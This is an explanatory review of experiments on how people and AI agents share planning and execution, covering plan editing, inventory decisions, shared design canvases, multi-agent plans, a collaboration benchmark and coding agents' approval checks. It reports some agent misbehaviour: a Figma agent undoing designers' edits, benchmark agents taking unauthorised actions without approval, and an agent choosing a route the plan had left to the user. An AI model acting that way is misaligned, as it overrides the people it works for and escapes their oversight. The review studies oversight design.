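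The delay could still be a serious problem. If a bus broke down with its lights flashing, the car might wait indefinitely, with traffic queuing behind it. Waymo would need more agents to provide second opinions, and agents who faced constant challenges might start confirming their first answer out of habit.

Staying still is also sometimes the riskier choice. The software behind the recall moved cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which was wrong beside a loading school bus but was what the ambulance crew in Austin needed. Designers therefore need a default for each kind of situation. Under Texas law, the default for a loading school bus is to stop. A car blocking an ambulance should move by default, and it should follow an agent's request to clear the road even when its software is uncertain, unless its sensors detect somebody in the way.

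## Two experiments on where people should step in when a language model plans or acts

Waymo's remote agents step in when a car sends them a request. Designers have more options when a language model plans a task and carries it out with software tools, because a person could revise the plan before the work starts, check each action, or do both. Two experiments have compared such arrangements. One varied whether people took part at the tactical level, the operational level or both. The other compared people who made every decision themselves with people who gave general guidance to a model that made the decisions. Both experiments fixed in advance who decided what, so they compare different ways of assigning clear roles.

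### Editing the plan or checking the actions

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent that wrote a numbered plan and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI first released in 2023. The six tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

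Each participant worked under one of four arrangements, with about 60 people in each. During planning, participants either had to accept the agent's plan or could add, delete, rewrite and split its steps. During execution, the agent either ran every action by itself or showed each one to the participant first. The participant could then approve the action, send comments so the agent would try again, or choose a different action and fill in its details by hand.

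He and colleagues rated each plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to plans that covered the whole request in enough detail. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as "calibrated" if a participant trusted a plan rated 5 or a correct result, or distrusted a lower-rated plan or an incorrect result.

| Stages the person took part in | Plan quality | Correct results | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the result |
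|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.8 | 54% | 51% | 66% |
| Execution only | 3.8 | 53% | 50% | 65% |
| Planning only | 3.6 | 47% | 50% | 64% |
| Both | 3.7 | 56% | 50% | 65% |

The last column leaves out tasks where editing made the plan worse. On average, editing slightly but significantly lowered plan quality. The averages for correct results and calibrated trust did not differ significantly between the arrangements. He and colleagues had predicted that taking part in either stage would improve both trust and performance, but none of their four hypotheses held across the tasks.

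People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who checked actions reported more effort. Those who did both needed so much longer that the researchers paid them for 10 minutes beyond the 30 they had expected the study to take.

Compared with people who took part in neither stage, those who edited plans were less confident in the plans, and those who checked actions were less confident in the execution. He and colleagues count this as a drawback, but some loss of confidence was reasonable because almost half of all results were wrong. The problem is that participants became no better at telling which results to doubt.

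### How editing helped one plan and damaged another

The averages conceal opposite effects in different tasks. This table shows the share of correct results for each task:

| Task | Agent's plan | Neither stage | Execution only | Planning only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
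| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

In the currency task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The agent's plan had two main steps, to log in and to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with the purchase and the sale listed under the second. The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars.

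An editor could fix the plan by splitting the second step in two. The tutorial had explained the rule, and the screen had a button for splitting steps. Even so, only about one editor in eight or ten ended up with both transactions.

People who could check the actions but not edit the plan failed every time. They could correct the purchase, but the plan had no later step for making the sale. This was a tactical mistake, and they had authority only over operational decisions.

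The plan for the alarms correctly set an alarm for 7.30 on weekday mornings, cancelled Thursday's, and set a new one for 8.00 on Thursday evening. When people edited this plan and the agent then ran it alone, correct results fell from 95% to 75%. A sensible-looking edit could easily cause such errors. For example, someone might merge the last two steps into "move Thursday's alarm to the evening". The agent would then carry out only one of the two actions, leaving Thursday with two alarms or none.

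Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting the last step was the right fix for the television plan. That step, "notify the user", matched none of the available actions and caused the agent to request the repair twice. But deleting a main step from the alarm plan would have removed something the user had asked for.

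A rough calculation shows when editing is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the share of plans that are flawed, $r$ the chance that an editor turns a failure into a success, and $d$ the chance that an editor does the reverse to a good plan. Editing increases the number of correct results only if

$$qr > (1-q)d, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

When people took part only in planning, editing raised the share of correct results by 10 percentage points in the currency task and lowered it by 20 in the alarm task. These were the best and worst results for editing alone, which also lowered the share in the other four tasks. With $r = 0.1$ and $d = 0.2$, more than two thirds of the plans would have to be flawed for editing to help overall. A better editing screen would change both values.

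For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request when carrying it out. The plan included a step to "ask users to select one route", but when nobody took part in execution, the agent selected the route itself. Writing a person's role into the plan therefore did not guarantee that the person would have it.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later action. In the Japan task, checking the actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, though most people who could have corrected the itinerary still ended with a wrong result. This was the only task in which taking part in execution brought a significant improvement.

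Some of the errors people had to catch occurred because the model was weak. The agent had a plan rated 5 in 717 runs and still produced a wrong result in 235 of them, nearly always because it got a detail wrong or could not produce a valid action.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, cites the experiment to support its recommendation that the agent plan alone and people take part in execution. According to He and colleagues, taking part in execution did bring more consistent benefits than editing. But the recommended arrangement produced 53% correct results, compared with 54% when nobody was involved, and the average was highest when people were involved in both stages. These averages did not differ significantly, so the experiment is a weak basis for a general rule.

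### Why people trusted flawed plans

Half of the agent's plans were correct, so someone who trusted every plan would have had calibrated trust 50% of the time. Participants came close to this. Among those who took part in neither stage, an average of 86% trusted each flawed plan and 87% trusted each correct one.

He and colleagues suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they seemed plausible. They were neatly organised and covered most of the request. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". The currency plan would have been fine for a human assistant to carry out. Its flaw was in how the software would interpret it, which a reader could not see from the wording.

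The study's scoring of trust makes the problem look somewhat worse than it was. Participants had to say whether a plan would lead to a correct outcome, but the researchers compared their answers with the plan's rating. The credit card plan was rated only 3, yet it led to correct results 78% of the time when the agent worked alone. The 79% of participants who trusted it all counted as wrong. The Japan plan was rated 5 and almost always led to a wrong result, but participants who trusted it counted as right. The currency task doesn't have this ambiguity, because 89% trusted a plan that never worked.

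Research with a newer agent supports the explanation. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on how users check the work of a web-browsing agent. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart, which emphasised the overall process most. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. In the third study, a redesigned screen helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than users of the old screen were. The samples are small, but this last result gives a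 reason not to judge an oversight screen by how confident its users feel.

One remedy is to make people question a plan before they accept the work based on it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a key step changed, some about both, and some about neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental workload. Participants thought the questions about changing a step were more helpful, even though they were less effective.

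In the currency task, it would have helped to ask whether each main step needed only one action. But the designer has to know which assumption matters, and a generic question might not have led anyone to that rule.

He and colleagues propose showing each step alongside the action the agent would take. An editor would then have seen a purchase of euros and no sale of dollars. They also suggest letting people change the plan after execution has begun, as some newer tools for joint planning do. People who noticed the missing sale in the currency task could then have added it.

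### Placing the orders or guiding the model

In a 2026 classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of a clothing product in a web game. Each week, someone had to decide how many units to order before knowing how many customers would come. Each sale earned a profit, each leftover unit cost money to store, and the shop lost any sale it could not fill from stock.

A conventional ordering algorithm made a recommendation each time. It calculated a target for the stock in the shop and on its way there:

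$$B = (1+L)\,\bar d + z\sqrt{1+L}\,s.$$

$L$ is the delivery time in periods, $\bar d$ is average past demand, and $s$ is its standard deviation, which measures how much demand varies. The factor $z$ sets the safety margin, which grows as lost sales become more expensive compared with storage. The algorithm then recommended ordering the difference between the target and the existing stock, up to a maximum.

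Suppose demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25, delivery takes one period, and a lost sale costs four times as much as storing a leftover unit. Then $z$ is 0.84 and the target is about 230. With 60 units in the shop and 100 on the way, the algorithm recommends ordering 70. If the 100 units have gone missing, the shop needs to order 170, but the algorithm still counts the lost shipment and recommends 70. Someone who noticed the loss could order about 141, the algorithm's maximum, or more.

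A language model could also notice such things. It received the algorithm's recommendation, the recent demand and deliveries, the date and a description of the product, and could recommend a different quantity with a written explanation. The experiment combined the algorithm, the model and the person in three ways:

| Arrangement | What the person did | Who placed the order |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and person | Saw the algorithm's recommendation | The person |
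| Algorithm, model and person | Saw both recommendations and the model's reasons | The person |
| Algorithm and model, with guidance | Could write advice to the model every four periods | The model |

Each order was an operational decision. Advice such as holding less stock in summer was tactical, although the researchers call it strategic. Participants were due to play three games, one under each arrangement. The products were swimwear, a blazer and trousers. Some participants did not finish, so there were 187 results instead of 207. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

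Each game's score was the profit divided by what the shop would have earned if it had met all demand with nothing left over. After adjustment for differences between people and products, people who placed the orders with the model's advice scored 0.068 higher than people who had only the algorithm (standard error 0.019, one-sided p = 0.00025) and 0.072 higher than people who guided the model (standard error 0.018, two-sided p = 0.00012). If meeting all demand with nothing left over would have earned £10,000, the 0.072 difference would be worth about £720.

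Subtracting one estimate from the other puts guidance about 0.005 below ordering with the algorithm alone, so people who wrote advice to a language model did about as well as people who ordered without one.

People who had the final decision also did better than the software alone. People with the algorithm's recommendation outperformed the algorithm (p = 0.0098), and people with the model's advice outperformed the model working with the algorithm (p = 0.000009). The researchers made no such comparison for guidance, so it is unclear whether the advice was better than no advice.

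People who placed the orders tended to depart from the model's recommendation after a jump in demand. They ordered fewer blazers than it suggested in summer and more as autumn approached. They also ordered more trousers in the later periods of a game in which a quarter of shipments never arrived. The people who gave guidance noticed the same problems. One wrote, "some orders may never arrive, make more generous orders".

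So the two groups probably differed more in how they could respond to problems than in which problems they noticed. If a shipment went missing just after a pause for guidance, the model would place three more orders before the person could comment. Advice to be "more generous" also left the amount up to the model, whether 20 extra units or 200. A person placing the orders could respond with an exact number in the next order.

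The experiment therefore changed several things at once. The person who ordered had the final say, acted four times as often and chose a number instead of writing a message. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger model, more frequent guidance or a better way of turning intentions into orders could narrow or reverse the gap.

Frequent decisions would take more effort in other kinds of work. In the game, an order was one number, but an agent's long task may involve hundreds of actions that take much longer to understand. People who approve coding agents' actions face the same problem. The participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted some checks while an agent was working, but one participant would rather have done the task alone than check every step. They accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate.

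The researchers also ran 1,320 simulated games without people, which show that the best way to divide a decision between a model and an algorithm can depend heavily on the circumstances. When delivery times were fixed, having the model forecast demand and the algorithm calculate the order worked best. When deliveries were unpredictable and some never arrived, that arrangement scored 0.218. Having the algorithm recommend an order and the model decide scored 0.385, because the model could recognise that a shipment was lost.

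The model had weaknesses that a supervisor would need to know about. In one simulation, demand varied around a steady average of about 100. After one period with demand of 145, the model concluded that demand had risen permanently and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand over the next five periods was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The model's explanation was as plausible as the flawed plans in He's experiment, but here sales over the next few periods showed that it was wrong.

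The model also gave little weight to the relative costs of lost sales and storage, and balancing the two is a strategic choice that belongs to whoever runs the shop. When the model ordered alone, it had leftover stock in 74% of periods if the two costs were equal and in 76% if a lost sale cost 19 times as much as storage. The algorithm alone had leftover stock in 47% and 60% of periods, respectively.

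### Who gained from working with the model

People who ordered with the model's advice scored 0.534 on average. The better of the two alternatives, a person with only the algorithm or the software with no person, averaged 0.484. This gain of about 10% (p = 0.0001) doesn't show that any individual did better than both alternatives.

Suppose the software alone scores 50, and two people working alone would score 40 and 60. Given the software, the weaker person copies it and gets 50, while the stronger one ignores it and gets 60. Their average is 55, compared with 50 for the people alone or the software alone. The whole gain comes from each person using the better of two existing options, and neither scores higher than that option would have scored on its own.

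To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to know how the same person would do on the same game with and without the model. Nobody can play the same game for the first time twice, so they calculated a minimum for the share of people who gained. Let $F_a(t)$ be the share of people whose better alternative would score $t$ or less, and $F_b(t)$ the share who score $t$ or less when they work with the model. Then

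$$P(\text{gain}) \geq \max_t\,[F_a(t) - F_b(t)].$$

For example, if 70% of people would score 50 or less with their better alternative, but only 30% would with the model's help, the help must raise at least 40% of people from 50 or less to above 50. The share who gain could be higher, since people can also improve without crossing 50.

| Product | Average gain over the better alternative (95% interval) | Minimum share of people who gained (95% interval) |
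|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazer | −0.012 (−0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | 0.022 (−0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The average gain was clear only for the swimwear. The software alone did so well on the blazer that 70% of the people who had only the algorithm scored no higher than it did, which left less room for improvement.

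The swimwear result is large enough to be convincing, but the results for the other two products are much less certain. All three intervals in the last column exclude zero, and the researchers conclude from this that a substantial share of people gained with every product. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method takes the largest gap between two curves, which can never be negative. With only about 20 people per group, chance alone would usually produce a gap even if the model's help made no difference.

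### What the results say about levels and conflict

Both groups of researchers found more benefit in letting people decide on individual actions than in having them work on the plan or give general advice. But deciding on individual actions gave people very different powers in the two experiments. People who approved an agent's actions in He's experiment had to follow a fixed plan, while those who chose the size of every order in the other experiment could change tactics at any time, for instance by building up stock before autumn.

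Participants in the inventory game also saw the results of one order before choosing later ones. People who checked actions in He's experiment could see the result of an action and have the agent try the step again, but they did each task only once, so they had no long run of similar decisions to learn from. The inventory result therefore supports giving people the final say where decisions are simple and frequent and the results come back quickly, but it provides little evidence about approving a one-time bank transfer.

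The experiment by He suggests matching a person's authority to the kind of error the machine is likely to make. People need to be able to change the plan if the agent leaves out transactions, and the selection if it picks the wrong itinerary. Designers may not know which error to expect. Involving people in both stages covers both errors, but it takes more work and damages some plans.

Neither experiment measured conflict over control. He's participants specified an action themselves 445 times and sent the agent comments 254 times, and the inventory researchers recorded how far people departed from the model's recommendation. These figures show disagreement or correction. But unlike the control switcher for the remotely operated robots, the agent did not try to reverse a decision once the person had made it. The guided model placed its own orders but was instructed to follow the person's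 guidance, and the researchers did not report how often it failed to do so.

The results therefore cannot show whether shared control causes more conflict than clear roles. They show that performance can vary a great deal between arrangements with clear roles, and that a clear boundary between planning and execution can leave a mistake that nobody can correct. A direct test would add an arrangement in which both the person and the agent could change the plan throughout, then count how often each reversed the other.

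Both experiments used models that are weak by the standards of late 2026. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), GPT-4o, a successor to the model He and colleagues used, scored 27% on complete plans, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 77%. As models produce fewer flawed plans, routine editing fixes fewer errors and risks spoiling more good plans. The remaining flaws may also be harder to spot, so better plans would not necessarily make people better at deciding which ones to trust.

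The main results of the inventory research come from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested newer models on inventory and other planning problems. The strongest, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, almost always matched or beat the best method in the paper each problem came from. It could do so even when it had to write a general algorithm before seeing the particular case, so one model could now supply both the advice and the algorithm in the classroom game.

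Baek's problems came with an exact mathematical description, whereas participants in the game had to notice for themselves when demand shifted or a shipment went missing. If a current model detected these changes reliably, people would have fewer orders to correct, and changing a good order could reduce their profit, just as editing the alarm plan led to wrong alarms.

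## People and AI agents working on the same plan at the same time

Some newer tools let a person and an AI agent both change a plan during the work, which neither of the two experiments above allowed. A person might rewrite step five while the agent carries out step two, or the two might edit the same drawing at once. According to *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), AI writing tools tend to take turns with the writer, although people have edited Google Docs together in real time since 2010. If sharing a task causes conflict, the conflict should appear in tools that don't require turns. The best evidence in favor of sharing also comes from these tools.

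### A shared plan with one owner for each step

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) designed Cocoa, a document editor for scientists with a built-in AI agent, after interviewing nine doctoral students. The students wanted help finding and understanding papers but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves.

A researcher highlights a question in their notes, such as how AI agents could ask people for feedback. The agent proposes a few plans, and the one the researcher picks appears in the document as an editable list. A switch beside each step gives it to the researcher or to the agent. A plan might look like this:

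| Step | Owner |
|---|---|
| List topics related to the question | Agent |
| Choose a few papers to start from | Researcher |
| Search for similar papers | Agent |
| Work out what the papers have in common | Researcher |

The researcher can run one step at a time or start the whole plan, in which case the agent works until it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. After any step, the researcher can correct the result, for example by removing irrelevant papers, and the agent then works from the corrected result. The researcher can also add, delete or reword steps, or take one back from the agent.

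In Cocoa, the researcher and the agent share the tactical plan, but only one of them at a time makes the operational decisions within a step. The agent waits during the researcher's steps, so the two do not compete over the same action. The researcher can also overrule the agent on any step. The main exception is that Cocoa automatically replaces later steps if an edit makes them pointless. Some participants wanted to keep the old steps because the results of those steps could still be useful.

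In the lab study, 16 researchers each worked on two open questions from their own projects, one with Cocoa and one with a chatbot beside the document. Both used the same agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Measure | Chatbot | Cocoa |
|---|---|---|
| "I could easily steer the system" (median, out of 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Ease of use (median, out of 5) | 4.5 | 4 |
| Usefulness of the results (median, out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
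| Time spent only reading results | 54% | 34% |
| Time spent correcting results | 3% | 15% |

Participants felt significantly more able to steer the agent with Cocoa than with the chatbot (p = 0.005), and none rated Cocoa lower on this measure. Their ratings of ease of use and the usefulness of the output did not differ significantly. Nobody graded the work independently. Cocoa also differed from the chatbot in several ways, and Feng and colleagues say they would need to test versions without particular features to find out which ones mattered.

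Step ownership probably explains little of the lab result, because most participants gave the agent every step, including those Cocoa had assigned to them. Some were curious about what the agent could do, and one said they had too little time to do the steps themselves. Of the 86 completed steps, participants reworded 28 and reassigned 15.

Ownership mattered more in the field, where seven of the 16 participants used Cocoa for a week on a real project. They kept more steps for themselves, often those that involved developing an argument or reading closely. One researcher, who had already done interviews for a study, had the agent look up the key literature, added details from the interviews, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. Another often kept the last step because it contained the project's main new idea, explaining that "no one has [done it] before so I don't trust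 the agent". The seven had already tried Cocoa and agreed to keep using it, so they may have liked it more than most people would. The field test also had no comparison group.

### Working on the same canvas

Two people drawing on one canvas can get in each other's way in ways that Cocoa's steps prevent. Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, with professional designers and an agent in Figma, a program for designing web pages and apps. The agent took spoken instructions and built the design piece by piece on the designer's canvas. A small character showed where it was working.

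Ten designers tried the first version. Watching the agent helped them predict what it would do next and notice misunderstandings early, and most wanted to step in before it finished. One wanted to "just jump in and show it" instead of explaining in words. But when they edited the canvas while the agent was working, it sometimes misread or undid their changes.

The agent could undo a designer's changes because it compared the canvas before and after each round of work without recording who had changed what. For example, if a designer turned a blue button green, the agent could mistake the change for an error and make the button blue again. The designer and the agent were then in conflict over control of an operational decision, and they had no rule for settling it. Designers who ran into this problem stopped intervening while the agent was working, so the number of clashes would have fallen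 during the session even though the agent had not improved.

Son and colleagues then built a second agent, Cleo, which separates the two sets of changes. It works out what its own tools should have produced and attributes any other difference on the canvas to the designer. Its written instructions say what to do next:

- Leave the designer's changes alone unless the designer asks for something else.
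- If the designer has done part of the task, do only the rest.
- If the designer has copied something, work on the original and ignore the copy.
- Keep the plan unless the designer's action conflicts with its overall direction. When in doubt, keep it.

So the fix needed both better information and a rule about whose changes take precedence. Once a designer changes the button, the designer in effect controls it, and the agent continues with everything else. This allocates roles without anyone having to define them before the work starts.

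Twelve other designers then did two tasks with Cleo and later explained their choices while watching recordings of themselves. The researchers divided the sessions into 255 turns, each covering the agent's work on one request. A single turn could include several kinds of behaviour:

| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69% |
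| Worked alongside it on the canvas | 34% |
| Gave it new instructions | 27% |
| Stopped it | 7% |

In 140 turns (55%), the designer only watched or did other work. Designers handed off completely when their own work mattered more than the agent's. They watched closely when they did not yet know what the agent could do. When they wanted a change, they gave instructions if it was easy to describe and edited the canvas themselves if it was easier to show, as with the spacing between elements. They stopped the agent when they thought it could not do the task or when they did not know how to correct it.

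The 34% includes turns in which a designer copied a half-finished element for use elsewhere, continued on a duplicate, or did a part of the task that the agent had not reached. Shared control in the narrow sense, where both parties work on the same element, therefore occurred in less than 34% of turns, but Son and colleagues do not give separate figures. Designers often seem to have avoided conflict by making a copy, which takes little effort in a design program.

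Designers also learned what they wanted by seeing the work in progress. In 4% of turns, an unfinished design gave them a new idea, and in 10% they saw that the work was ready for detailed refinement. An approval screen at the end would have come too late for some of these insights. This is the study's best argument for designers and agents working at the same time, because it would hold even if the agent made no mistakes.

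It is less certain whether Cleo ended the clashes. Son and colleagues write that designers could step in without disrupting Cleo's work, but the researchers did not count clashes with either agent, and different designers used each agent on different tasks. The researchers also did not compare the quality of the designs.

The rule that human edits stand has the same drawback as having a car always adopt its driver's path. If a designer accidentally pushes a line of text off the page, Cleo's instructions require it to leave the line there. An edit can also be ambiguous. A designer who turns one button green may want only that button green, or may be showing the agent how to treat all of them. Son and colleagues suggest that agents infer the intended scope from context, which Cleo does only to a limited extent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an alternative for shared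 documents, in which the interface shows when both parties have edited the same passage and helps resolve the conflict. That would protect against slips on both sides but interrupt the designer more often.

### Steering a plan for several agents

A plan with many connected steps also raises the question of how much the AI should be allowed to change in response to a comment. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with plans for four specialised agents, which handled web searches, mathematics, code and everyday reasoning. (Its lead author is not the He of the plan-editing experiment.) Each plan appeared on screen as a diagram, with boxes for the steps and arrows for the results that one step passed to another.

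One task was to find the profit on a house that someone bought for $80,000 and repaired for $50,000. The repairs raised its value by 150%, to $200,000, so the profit is $70,000. A plan that leaves out the step of adding the repair cost to the purchase price gives $120,000 instead.

Thirteen people from one industrial research lab repaired such plans with two versions of the program, each doing four tasks per version. In the basic version, they could write a comment and have the AI rewrite the whole plan, or change boxes and arrows by hand. The advanced version added two tools. Targeted feedback let the user select part of the plan and have the AI rewrite only that part. Structural edits let the user merge several steps or split one, with the option of having the AI work out the details.

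| Average result | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71% | 63% |
| Completeness of the plan (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Minutes per task | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Mental effort of editing by hand (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Separate operations | 30 | 45 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but did not lead to better plans, contrary to the researchers' expectations. With 52 tasks in each version, the difference was four correct answers, too few to show that the tools did harm.

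People liked targeted feedback because it limited what the AI could change. One compared asking for a whole new plan to "rolling a dice", and worried that it could "blow up" the existing one. To check whether this caution was justified, the researchers ran a separate test without users. They damaged 200 correct plans in 1,150 ways and gave the AI a description of each repair. Rewriting the whole plan was fairly safe. For every type of repair, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average, while targeted feedback left all of them unchanged.

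For the arithmetic problems, the researchers also ran the repaired plans to see whether the answers were right. These figures leave out the few repairs that did not fit back into the plan:

| Repair needed | AI rewrites the whole plan | AI sees and rewrites only one part | AI rewrites one part but sees the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% |
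| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |

Limiting the AI to a set part of the plan worked well when it reworded a step but badly when it added one. In the house example, an AI shown only the last step might miss the repair costs available elsewhere in the plan. Showing it the whole plan helped, but not enough. Limiting the AI's authority can therefore protect the rest of a plan and still lead to a wrong answer. Clear boundaries had a similar effect when a person and an agent carried blocks without seeing each other.

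The users also grew tired. They checked intermediate results early in a session but later accepted answers that looked plausible. He, Kim and colleagues contrast this with a rise in trust from 3.6 to 5.5 out of 7, but the two figures measure different things. The first is people's trust in language models' answers in general, and the second is their trust in the merge and split tools. The decline in checking is more worrying, because being able to change any step at any time is of little use to people who have stopped checking the results.

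### More participation, with simulated people

The studies so far are too small to show how participation affects success across many kinds of task. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 397 tasks, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 simulates the human participants, who are customers, colleagues or negotiators. Real people only checked a sample of the scenarios.

The benchmark compares an agent working alone with an "equal partnership", in which it can ask questions, receive feedback and request approval for protected actions. At a third level, the simulated human also volunteers information. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed as the agent:

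| Kind of task | Agent alone | Equal partnership | Human volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research proposals | 13% | 67% | 70% |
| Bargaining | 7% | 33% | not tested |
| Coding | 39% | 52% | 63% |
| Retail service | 34% | 43% | not tested |
| Telecom service | 2% | 9% | not tested |
| Airline service | 16% | 10% | not tested |

Across five models, partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing, apparently because it could not use the help.

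Part of the gain came from the design of the tasks. In the service tasks, the customer holds information that the agent needs, so an agent that cannot ask is likely to fail. Wu and colleagues left these tasks out of the third level for this reason. The term "equal partnership" also overstates the human's role, since the agent does most of the work and the human mainly responds. The human is closer to an adviser with a veto than to a partner who changes the plan together with the agent.

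The veto clearly reduced unauthorised actions. On 35 tasks with actions that needed permission, an agent that could only ask questions avoided unauthorised actions 51% of the time, while one that could only request approval avoided them every time. Someone who answers an agent's questions may know a good deal about its plans and still not be asked for approval before it acts.

At the third level, the extra help led to success on 27 tasks that had failed under partnership, but to failure on 13 that had succeeded. For research proposals, the counts were eight and seven. In the new failures, the information came too early or distracted the agent. However, the human's "initiative" was one prepared message sent at a fixed point, and a real colleague might have waited for a better moment.

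The simulated human's behavior could matter more than its authority. In bargaining, the agent's success rate varied by 63 points across three simulated personalities, more than twice the gain from partnership. Real people vary in ways that GPT-4.1 may not reproduce, and unlike the users who repaired plans, it does not get tired. The results are therefore better evidence of what agents can do with help than of what help real people would give them.

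### What made sharing workable

The first Figma agent shows what happens when a person and an agent can change the same object and neither has priority. Cocoa and Cleo both limit this sharing by giving the person the final say and making clear, at least for the moment, which pieces of work the agent should leave alone. This partly supports the claim that clear roles avoid conflict. But each role covers only a single step or button, and the person can change it quickly, so nobody has to divide the whole job in advance.

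When an agent shows what it intends to do, a person can object before the work is done. Cocoa shows the steps to come, and the Figma agents show each change as they make it. One Cocoa user checked each list of papers before going on, to avoid wasting computation on steps that would have to be rerun. The agent should also be able to tell what the person is doing. The first Figma agent could see the designer's edits but not whose they were, which was enough to cause the trouble.

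Both systems also benefit from work that is easy to undo. A researcher can delete an irrelevant paper, and a designer can go back to an earlier copy, but correcting an email or a bank transfer a few seconds later may achieve nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest giving risky steps, such as those involving passwords, to the person even if the agent could do them. The person and the agent would still share the plan, but only the person would take actions that can't be reversed.

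Faster agents may give people less opportunity to work alongside them. Son and colleagues point out that if an agent finishes a request almost instantly, people will review the finished work instead of joining in. The designers who discovered their preferences by watching the agent work would then need another way to discover them, perhaps by comparing several complete versions.

The small size of these studies is a more serious limit than the age of their models. If a shared workspace led to the loss of something important in one session out of 100, a study of 12 people with one session each would have only an 11% chance of including even one such loss. That risk may be acceptable for a web page with a saved copy, but it would not be for a company's live customer database, and all of these experiments were too small to detect it reliably.

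## Coding agents that act within limits and approvals set by people

Unlike the design agents, a coding agent rarely shares a canvas with a person. The person describes a task and its limits, the agent edits files and runs commands for minutes or hours, and the person approves either some of its actions or only the result.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) measured this division in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. So people kept most of the strategic and tactical planning and left most of the operational planning to the agent. These figures depend on how accurately a language model identified who made the decisions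 in each session.

Claude Code used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic explained in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Since August 2026, a second program has checked each action instead, on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This program blocks actions that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

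With the GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI's coding agent Codex can ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, Codex makes sensible assumptions where it can, but it waits for the user on consequential decisions. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI advises developers to specify the outcome they want and which decisions need the user, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*.

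Roles are clear in both products, and the agent seldom competes with the person over a decision. The danger is that the person approves an action without understanding it, or is never told about it.

### An operator who kept the final decisions

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe an operator who delegated more than most. She had no formal training in software engineering and used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with note-taking. She could not have written the code herself and could not realistically check it line by line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

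Each change went through several stages:

1. The operator described a feature, then approved or revised the agent's proposed approach.
2. The agent wrote the code, and the project's tests ran on it.
3. A separate agent, which had not seen the first one's conversation, reviewed the change.
4. The operator tried the feature in a private copy of the platform.
5. The change entered production, meaning the live platform, only if she approved it.

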